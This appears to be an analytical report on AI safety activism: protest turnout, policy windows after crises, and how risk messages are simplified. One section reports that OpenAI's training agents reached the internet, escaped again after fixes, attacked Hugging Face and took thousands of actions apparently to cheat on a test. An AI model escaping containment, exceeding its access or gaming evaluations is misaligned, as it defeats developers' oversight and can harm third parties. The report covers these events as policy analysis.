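Two protests are too few to show a trend, and small changes in the counts make a large difference. PauseAI had expected more than 100 people at the summer protest, according to its *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* (2025), while the commenter under Miller's post thought about 75 came. Pull The Plug, which co-organised the February march, counted 500 people over the whole day, but a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands". The commenter thought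 only about 150 of the marchers had come with PauseAI, which Miller considers a bit low.

The last column of the table gives the turnout that each assumption predicts for PauseAI UK's next big London march, on 21 November 2026.

| Assumption | Doubling time | A million marchers | Predicted for 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people, then 300 | 2.75 months | November 2028 | 2,700 |
| 75 people, then 300 | 4 months | January 2030 | 1,400 |
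| 300 people, slower growth | 6 months | January 2032 | 830 |
| 300 people, PauseAI UK's own estimate | 7 months | December 2032 | 710 |
| 75 people, then 150 | 8 months | August 2034 | 320 |

Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the November turnout at "hundreds". Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*, a Russian report relying on the state news agency TASS, put it at about 1,000. Even the higher figure is far below 2,700, so growth has been slower than the first two protests suggested. Doubling every six to eight months fits the reports better.

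Turnout in San Francisco has been less encouraging. Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen protesters on 17 September in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, when AI was leading the news and PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups had just jumped. enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»* reports that about 150 people came to another protest in the city in mid-November, a number within the range of estimates for the March protest there.

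Pull The Plug planned its next London march for 5 December 2026. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites climate, anti-racist, trade union and student blocs, and complains of surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage. Because marchers could come for any of these causes, even a very large crowd would be weak evidence of support for a pause.

Miller told the commenter that nobody should take the exact seven-month figure seriously. He also said that turnout depends heavily on how much work goes into organising, and that a protest in February 2025 was small because he had been busy. Some of the growth may therefore reflect extra organising as well as wider public concern.

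But Miller expects AI progress to be the main source of the movement's growth. He thinks people need different amounts of evidence before they worry, and each advance in AI convinces a few more of them. If he is right, faster AI progress would leave the movement less time but also make it grow faster. Worried people still have to decide to march, though, and the September protest in San Francisco suggests few do so at once.

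If the number of marchers kept doubling every seven months, it would reach only about 10,000 by February 2029. PauseAI UK's plan for a mass movement relies on a serious AI accident to bring out the rest. One commenter gave the plan about a 0.5 percent chance of success, multiplying a 50 percent chance that the growth continues, a 10 percent chance of a big enough accident and a 10 percent chance that the government then acts. Miller put the chance of such an accident at 30 percent and replied that a government would be fairly likely to act after one, but neither Miller nor the commenter had much evidence for these numbers.

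### The 3.5 percent rule

Activists often cite the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that campaigns succeed once 3.5 percent of the population takes part. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth later found that none of the campaigns had failed if 3.5 percent of the population took part at their peak. That share would be about 2.4 million people in Britain or 12 million in the United States. In 2020 Chenoweth reported two exceptions, in Brunei and Bahrain, and described the figure as a rule of thumb.

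The campaigns in that research were trying to topple a government, end an occupation or win independence. A ruler can't govern if enough workers strike and enough soldiers refuse orders. An AI company mainly needs specialists, chips and electricity, so it can carry on without the cooperation of most citizens. A campaign for AI safety also needs a legislature to write a detailed law and fund its enforcement, which a crowd can't do itself. Very few campaigns ever reached 3.5 percent, and some of those may have grown that large because people joined when the government already looked likely to fall.

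Elected governments can also wait for a protest to pass. Police estimated that 750,000 people marched in London against the Iraq war in February 2003, and organisers claimed up to two million. Britain joined the invasion the following month. PauseAI UK's plan assumes that a million marchers would oblige the prime minister to open negotiations for a pause, but the Iraq march suggests he could refuse.

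Chenoweth's 3.5 percent rule doesn't set a minimum either. Most of the successful campaigns in Chenoweth's research involved less than 3.5 percent of the population, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving got its law with a far smaller share.

### A smaller movement may be enough

da Rui and Fournes argue that PauseAI can organise a focused constituency in time under a wide range of AI timelines. The New Hampshire email experiment supports the idea that small numbers can matter, but it is much weaker evidence that they could win a treaty.

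PauseAI UK plans to recruit 10,000 dedicated volunteers instead of a million marchers. About 20 in each constituency would email their MP and go to meetings together. Miller's model is the US sugar lobby, and he quotes a politician who got calls for five weeks from people whose jobs depended on sugar. But those callers were protecting their own wages, so by Olson's argument PauseAI would probably find volunteers harder to recruit and keep.

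When Miller wrote, PauseAI UK had about 20 people who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably came to events. If those 100 doubled every seven months, they would reach 10,000 in just under four years, around the beginning of 2030. Miller put the chance of reaching that number before transformative AI at about 20 percent with his current staff and 50 percent with a staff of ten. He was raising money, so his estimates may be optimistic.

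A small group can sometimes get a response within months. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter in which more than 60 politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, but a couple of months after the letter it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have planned to do this anyway.

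Elite persuasion can be slow as well. Three years after Sunak's summit, Britain still had no binding law on frontier AI. California passed SB 53 only a year after the veto of SB 1047, but the new law was much weaker. How quickly a law passes may therefore depend more on how strict it is than on whether insiders or marchers campaign for it.

### How timelines change the best mix

Long timelines strengthen the case for a mass movement. If AGI arrives around 2050, campaigners have more time than the abolitionists needed to end the slave trade. Safety policies would also have to survive several changes of government, so it would matter more that voters notice a repeal. But the movement would have to last just as long, and urgent warnings can count against it later. In November, one marcher told reporters that experts were warning of superintelligence in "as little as one or two years", according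 to Yeni Şafak. If superintelligence doesn't arrive by then, some supporters may leave and opponents will quote the prediction. Campaigners could avoid this by arguing that the risk is too high without giving a date.

A donor can expect powerful AI soon and still have good reason to fund a movement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lobbyists have a 10 percent chance of winning an adequate law within three years and a 15 percent chance within fifteen, while organisers have a 2 percent chance within three years and a 30 percent chance within fifteen. If a donor who can fund only one of them thinks powerful AI will arrive in either three years or fifteen, lobbyists are the better choice only if the chance of three years is above about 65 percent. If organisers' fifteen-year chance is 20 percent instead of 30, that threshold falls to about 38 percent.

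Someone nearly certain that AI will transform the world by 2029 should put most of their effort into briefing policymakers and drafting legislation. They should also organise people who are already worried, especially in the constituencies of legislators whose votes matter most, but they have little reason to plan for a march of a million people. Someone who expects transformative AI in the early or mid-2030s should train organisers and start local groups now, because both take years to produce results. For someone who expects it in the 2040s, it makes sense to build organisations that can outlast their founders, with paying members and supporters in every major party.

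Most safety money has gone to work aimed at elites, so a small grant might achieve more if it goes to a movement, even if the donor expects advanced AI fairly soon. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and when Miller wrote in 2026, it had funding only until the end of June.

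## What must be in place before an AI accident or scandal draws public attention?

Campaigners need drafted laws, willing legislators, trained organisers and money in place before an AI accident or scandal, because public attention usually fades before anyone can assemble them. In 2026 a cyberattack by AI agents and one researcher's resignation brought catastrophic AI risk to a far larger audience than years of campaigning had. Politicians proposed many laws in response, but by early December Congress had not agreed on one.

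### How sudden events change policy

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that problems, proposals and politics develop mostly independently. Specialists may spend years refining a proposal that no politician has time for. A policy window opens when a crisis or an election makes politicians receptive, and an advocate can then present the existing proposal as a solution to the new problem. The window closes when the event leaves the news or politicians feel they have dealt with it, and it can also close because nobody has a workable proposal.

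Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued over oil spill laws for more than a decade, so it had bills to work from, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the spill. Hurricanes often did more damage but led to less new policy on prevention, partly because few organised groups were pressing for it.

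An AI accident or scandal could set off what Mark and Paul Engler, who write about social movements, call a "moment of the whirlwind". As da Rui and Fournes explain the idea, far more people take part than a movement has ever organised, and demands that looked impossible briefly become achievable. Only a movement that already exists can take advantage of this. On Kingdon's theory, a few specialists with a bill and a sponsor might be enough. The Englers put more weight on the crowd, which needs someone to suggest where to go and what to ask for.

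PauseAI expected an AI accident or scandal to draw public attention. Before September, da Rui and Fournes wrote that a pause would almost certainly require such an event, public support, agreement among experts and leaders, several willing governments and a treaty design ready to use. PauseAI planned to organise the public and leave most of the treaty design to policy groups.

### From the break-in to the White House

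According to PauseAI's *Into the endgame* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had first reached the internet on 26 May, during training. OpenAI noticed on 4 July, when their activity crashed an internal system. It fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training two days later. The agents got out again, and OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the attack on Hugging Face was coming from its own servers. PauseAI wants this kind of training to stop, and its account reflects that, but press accounts of the attack are also alarming. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that there were 700 agents. Townhall's *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (2026) reports that they took more than 17,000 actions over a few days, apparently to help them cheat on a test.

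The attack was only partly a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It showed that much worse harm was possible, but it had no visible victims, and OpenAI had known about the first escape for weeks before the public heard anything.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". His post got over 170 million views, according to Understanding AI. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him, and the singer Sheryl Crow mentioned his departure on Instagram.

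Employees had quit over similar fears before. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, but neither drew a comparable response. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests that the Hugging Face attack had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong, and that worries about jobs and data centres had made them more willing to listen. If she is right, Coxon's timing did more than his message to draw public attention.

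Coxon gave his new audience little to do. Forlini complained that he named no law to pass and no project to stop, and that his main appeal was to other researchers. Coxon favoured agreements between companies to slow down, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but offered no bill for a legislator to introduce. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, so investigators had no specific wrongdoing to pursue.

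Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment.

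On Monday 14 September Fournes, in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, told people in AI safety to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and policymakers, protesting and speaking out. He wanted Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, and Andy Burnham to host a summit on it. The US and China agreed only to a dialogue later that month. That week, IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners had gathered outside Downing Street.

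Trump called the danger a hoax on the same Monday and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the industry could police itself and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But Johnson also said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. On 29 September Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

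### How many people joined, and how many stayed?

PauseAI had been getting roughly 50 volunteer applications a week. A Guardian article republished by Formosa Deportiva reports that sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. That is about one sign-up for every 250,000 views of his post. This ratio understates his effect, because many people will have viewed the post more than once and others may have joined a different group or phoned a legislator, but a huge audience still produced fairly few volunteers.

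The 681 new volunteers were more than a small organisation could easily handle. If a coordinator spent half an hour with each, it would take about 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks, compared with 25 hours for the usual 50. Fournes wrote in his appeal that PauseAI was "capacity constrained".

Sign-ups also don't measure how many people stayed active. If one in ten was still active three months later, PauseAI would have gained about 68 people across 17 countries. Turnout at its London march in November suggests the movement had grown since February, but far less than the one-week jump in sign-ups.

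Experienced organisers can put newcomers to work quickly. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action, joined Pull The Plug after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. Within weeks she was working with a former climate protester and an anti-nuclear campaigner, and she filmed two activists disrupting an industry dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. The group had about 300 members and money from an anonymous donor who works in AI.

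PauseAI had less financial security, though a donor had promised enough to keep it going for about two months past October. In early December a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign. WPXI describes the campaign's budget as seven figures, so Irreplaceable planned to spend more on it than PauseAI had spent since 2023. The money came too late for the September surge but may be well timed for the new Congress.

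Polling in October suggests that Coxon's warning persuaded few people to fear AI, though it may have made those who already did more willing to act.

### Why did Congress not act?

| What campaigners need | Ready in September 2026 | Missing or late |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted policy | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act, a federal testing bill | A proposal that most advocates supported |
| Legislative sponsors | Republicans and Democrats jointly behind each of those bills | Party leaders willing to hold a vote |
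| Spokespeople | Coxon, and established advocates such as Daniel Kokotajlo | A shared demand to repeat in interviews |
| Contact lists | ControlAI's relationships with British parliamentarians | Fournes was urging people to cold-call politicians |
| Trained organisers | PauseAI groups that protested in Paris, London and Berlin | Enough staff to absorb new volunteers |
| Money | A few months' funding for PauseAI | Irreplaceable's campaign, which began in December |

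Congress had little time to act before the midterms. Two days after Coxon's post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". The House was about to recess until after the election. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had revived several cross-party bills, but Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before it left.

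Legislators who wanted to act disagreed about what to do. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put safety under the Commerce Department, but its limits on state laws made it unpopular with some safety advocates. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, for a "kill switch" bill that would leave the switch in the companies' hands. In July, such a switch would have done little good until OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. By mid-November, Crowell & Moring had described at least ten bills and frameworks on AI safety and cybersecurity.

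Even if campaigners had agreed with each other, they probably could not have won a federal law that autumn, because the president was opposed and the House was away. But they could have made better use of the election by writing a short pledge in advance, which worried voters could have asked every candidate to sign from the day Coxon resigned. Guardrails Action was pressing politicians for commitments in October, but by then AI had to compete with every other issue in the last weeks of the campaign.

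ControlAI was better prepared in Britain. Alex Sobel happened to introduce its superintelligence bill on the day Coxon resigned, and ControlAI had already spent nearly two years getting to know parliamentarians. That work probably explains the quick support from other MPs and peers better than Coxon's post does, though it did not win over ministers.

Congress had not settled the basic disputes by December. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might proceed with a stricter FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Ted Lieu had privately suggested a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own powers.

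### Did the public change executives' minds?

Amodei's essay appeared soon after Coxon's post, but public pressure may not have caused it. Anthropic had already said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflicted, according to Mint. Coxon himself thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies to slow down more likely. The incidents gave executives a reason to worry about their own systems, whatever voters thought.

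Staff pressure probably also mattered. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter had 1,095 signatures from the main companies by 28 July, according to figures quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026). About 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Anthropic was also the first of the three to promise to let in outside evaluators. This fits the idea that staff influenced Amodei, but it could also be because a company founded on safety concerns attracts both employees who sign such letters and executives who agree with them.

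The White House accord is better evidence of public influence. Trump called the danger a hoax, yet two weeks later he signed an agreement about it, when AI was a leading news story and the midterms were five weeks away. He may have hoped that a voluntary deal would reduce the demand for a law. Kingdon's theory suggests that it could, because the policy window closes once politicians feel they have dealt with a problem, even if they have done very little.

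Once public attention fades, it will be easier to tell why companies gave evaluators access. An executive who mainly feared voters could quietly limit what the evaluators see, while one who was alarmed by the incidents would have good reason to keep giving them access.

### The trouble with relying on a wake-up call

In spring 2025, Leicht warned in *Do You Need A Wake-Up Call?* that the large effects of AI might soon reshape policy. He thought nobody was prepared, though some people believed they were. The events of 2026 mostly support him. PauseAI had predicted a triggering event and explained why it needed to be ready, but it still lacked the staff and money to make full use of one. Waiting for a wake-up call also assumes that people will still be able to respond after the first really serious accident.

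Groups other than safety campaigners can also use public attention. In the week after Coxon's post, two House members were setting up a caucus for small AI businesses, whose goals included a federal framework for regulating AI. Anthropic later gave members of Congress a complete draft bill. The bill was based on a framework Anthropic had published in June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the escapes. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk.

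Under Anthropic's draft, the department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order directly. The Cato Institute makes a respectable argument for requiring the government to justify a shutdown before a judge, warning that a president could otherwise use broad shutdown powers against companies whose models produce content he dislikes. But a dangerous model may cause harm before a judge rules. Legislators who need text quickly could easily adopt Anthropic's version because it is already written.

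Haste causes problems even when no company drafts the bill, as with the gap in the AI Kill Switch Act. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The government later relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, until Congress ended the programme in 2015. Forlini quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who feared that Coxon's vague warnings would likewise lead to "terrible policy".

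Campaigners can reduce this danger by drafting laws in quiet periods and checking them against past incidents. Any bill written before the next crisis should at least cover what happened at Hugging Face. Congress could also give an emergency law an expiry date, which would force it to revisit any mistakes. But the companies would then get a second chance to defeat the law when fewer people were paying attention, so campaigners would have to keep their supporters organised until the renewal vote.

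The House may be better prepared for the next AI incident. Its new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to investigate the causes of incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond, drawing on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Legislators would have an explanation from colleagues in both parties within days. But the company responsible will often know the most about what went wrong, and the caucus cannot make it share its records.

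## What happens to AI risk arguments when they are simplified for a mass audience?

When people simplify a warning that advanced AI may escape human control, they usually drop the probability first, then the conditions and any mention of expert disagreement. Many of these omissions do little harm, although Vaughan's fidelity argument was that they are the main danger of mass outreach. Simplification does serious harm when the short version is false or commits people to a policy that no longer fits the technology. Officials often hear a distorted argument too, though it is distorted in different ways.

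### From a survey to a placard

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to estimate the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high answers. The question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them.

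The table follows this claim from the survey to a placard, whose wording is invented.

| Stage | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | A median 5 percent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | The researchers' reasons |
| 2023 statement, which ControlAI shows to lawmakers | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | The probability, and the researchers who think it negligible |
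| ControlAI's statement, which lawmakers sign | Superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" | Any doubt that harm would follow |
| Book title | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | What "it" is, and how someone would build it |
| Placard | "AI will kill us all" | The "if" |

AI risk arguments lose their expressions of doubt when they are condensed into briefings, well before they reach protest signs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone. Someone who reads only the title could conclude that no safe method could ever exist.

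Losing the "if" matters even more. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone will build superintelligence, and a 10 percent chance that it would then kill everyone. Another person puts these chances at 10 and 50 percent. Both put the overall danger at 5 percent, but the first person has more reason to make superintelligence safe, and the second to make sure nobody builds it. The placard puts the danger at 100 percent. Taken literally, it also leaves no reason to pass a law, because everyone will die regardless.

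### When a short version becomes false

A simplification is harmless if it leaves the listener with a rough but correct belief. A campaigner can accurately say that many leading scientists think AI could cause human extinction, but not that scientists agree it will. The book's title fairly summarizes what its authors believe, but it is misleading when a campaigner presents it as the view of experts in general.

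Simplification can also easily drop definitions. Researchers at MIT asked experts how severe the harm from different AI risks might be. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A leaflet claiming that experts see a 10 percent chance of AI killing a million people would misstate this finding, because a large enough financial loss would also count.

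The 10 percent figure also applies only if governments and companies add no new safeguards. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, they expected less severe harm, though they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent for several risks, including dangerous AI capabilities. A campaign that leaves out this condition omits some of the best evidence that its proposals would help.

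### Demands that go out of date

The demand in a slogan such as "Pause AI" can stop making sense as AI develops. Leicht argues that people join a movement because of a vague idea and some specific demands, and then judge its success by whether it wins those demands. Leaders who change the demands can therefore look like traitors, and the movement may split. But AI policy has to change often, because developers keep finding new ways to make systems more capable. Leicht's examples of demands that would now be unworkable are a pause at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and a threshold of around 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model.

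The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, then three years after a model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, an equally capable one would need only 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold. A developer could also train a smaller model and let it use more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. As chips got cheaper, some fairly harmless models would exceed the threshold.

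Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Leicht points out that nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so it is harder to convince supporters that a new demand serves the old goal. Some apparent victories may be harmful. If companies kept their most advanced models for internal use, campaigners might celebrate, but outsiders would know less about those models, which can do harm even when unreleased, as at Hugging Face.

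PauseAI argues that a movement needs one clear demand and can leave the details to specialists. At the London march in February 2026, its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told people with very different worries that they had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down", as Transformer reported. In a 2023 post quoted by Transformer, the writer Erik Hoel similarly argued that activism was the right response to climate change in 1970, even though nobody had a foolproof plan.

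This answers the threshold problem well. The demand to "slow down" contains no number that can go out of date, and specialists can write a law that allows for change. The AI Act, for instance, lets the European Commission revise its threshold without passing a new law. Leicht's GPT-4 example is also weaker than it looks. A pause at that level became unworkable because campaigners didn't get one, and PauseAI could ask for a pause at today's level instead.

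The answer works less well once legislators offer a compromise. If a bill would pause only training runs above a certain size, the movement has to tell its supporters whether to accept it, and specialists may disagree. Opinion polls may not help, because support for a ban can depend on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group the AI Policy Institute, reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. When the choice was between an outright ban and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. But only 21 percent chose a ban on more powerful AI when the other option was binding oversight. A movement could therefore win many supporters by calling for a ban and find that most of them would accept binding oversight instead.

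### Do extinction stories crowd out other harms?

Critics have long complained that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this complaint on 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

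The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Participants continued to think immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

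Campaigners can therefore talk about extinction without much fear of making readers indifferent to bias or job losses. But the experiments measured only what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. Extinction could still displace other subjects in newspapers and parliaments, because they have limited space and time.

### Messages that make people act

The AI risks that frighten people most may not be the ones that make them act. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer. Yet in the group's randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, people were most willing to act over environmental harm, which scored 100 on the trial's index, compared with 58 for job losses and 14 for extinction. Over a quarter of the participants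 also signed a real petition for AI regulation. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group had planned to measure such actions because polls had found plenty of concern about AI but few people acting on it.

Extinction also came last in the American ranking test by Trippenbach and colleagues, so it has done badly in two countries and with two methods. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. But the 1983 film *The Day After* alarmed the public about nuclear war, even though viewers had not lived through one. They think the film worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

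Both tests took place before the attack on Hugging Face, which by the same reasoning may have made loss of control easier to imagine. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held after the attack, in late July and August, in which participants turned a dial to show how they felt about what they heard. One sequence appealed to conservative and liberal men and women alike. It began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and only then described a future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and these were not a randomised trial, so something other than the order may explain the appeal. The results still suggest that campaigners could raise extinction later in the conversation instead of dropping it.

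People are also not very good at predicting what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a study in which people said they would respond best to gentle, polite climate messages. When the researchers tested different messages on 350,000 Facebook users, the urgent ones worked better. The test by Trippenbach and colleagues may have the same weakness, because it relied on people's judgement of which message would make them act. This objection applies less to the British trial, to the extent that it measured real signatures.

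The length of an explanation may matter as much as its subject. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52 percent of people were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk after reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, and 56 percent were more supportive of federal regulation. A pilot study is weak evidence, but it's plausible that an unfamiliar danger needs several minutes of explanation. If so, a 45-minute briefing suits an argument about extinction much better than a placard does.

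### What officials hear instead

An adviser who briefs an official has time to include probabilities and objections. She also has a strong temptation to tie the danger to something the official already cares about, and a chain of reasonable-sounding steps can then reverse the argument:

1. Advanced AI may escape human control.
2. AI is therefore a threat to national security.
3. America must not let China get the most powerful AI first.
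4. American companies should build it faster.

The fourth step makes the danger in the first one worse. The threat changes between the second and third steps, from the AI system itself to the country that owns it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the risk of losing control of AI seriously in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), but argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China and would end up building superintelligence in a government project. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. This is the sort of response Landau-Taylor expected, though nobody has shown that safety warnings led to it.

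Appeals to economic gain can fail in a less obvious way. An adviser might tell a minister that safety rules will make customers trust AI and buy more of it. A minister persuaded by this argument has a reason to drop safety testing when it delays a profitable product.

Recasting AI risk as a security issue has sometimes worked well, as the survival of Britain's renamed AI Security Institute suggests. But the same language may not appeal to voters. The AI Policy Institute found that support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how it framed the question, and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models.

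Slogans lose more of the argument than the versions presented to elites, but the elite versions are probably more dangerous when they are wrong, because they can persuade someone with power to support the opposite policy. Critics can correct a false claim on a placard because it is public, while a misleading claim made to an official in a private meeting may go unchallenged for years unless the official asks someone else.

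### The cost of exaggerating

Some influential people dismissed the whole subject because they thought advocates were exaggerating. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called talk of existential risk "fearmongering", and critics in the *Washington Post* who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that a House of Lords committee considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated but did not rule out catastrophe. More than forty peers later backed ControlAI's statement, so this scepticism was not permanent.

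Exaggerated forecasts are especially damaging to a campaigner's credibility if they come with a date. Suppose a campaigner tells a voter that the chance of an AI disaster within five years is 90 percent, a sceptic tells her it is 10 percent, and she thinks each is equally likely to be right. If five years pass without a disaster, she should now give the campaigner only a 10 percent chance of having been right. If he had said 20 percent, she would still give him about 47 percent. A campaigner who warns of extinction has strong reason to forecast cautiously, because he can't regain credibility by being proved right if nobody survives.

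### Does admitting uncertainty make people less worried?

Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust less than campaigners might fear. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues report five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Telling people that a number was uncertain reduced their trust in it only slightly, and mostly when the researchers used vague words instead of a numerical range. The experiments dealt with facts such as unemployment figures, so the results may not apply to forecasts about superintelligence, but they suggest that "5 to 10 percent" is a better way to express uncertainty than "some experts think it might happen".

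Arguments for AI risk may be less persuasive when presented with counterarguments. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an AI-generated summary, describes a survey of about 570 people. Those who also saw counterarguments lowered their estimate of existential risk more often than they raised it. Those who saw only the arguments for AI risk were slightly more likely to raise their estimate.

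An event at Harvard in March 2026 had the opposite result. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then raised objections in a conversation with him that lasted about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after the event. The median estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. The survey is weak evidence about the general public, because the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and Soares helped write the study. But it shows that a speaker can face objections in public and still leave many listeners more worried.

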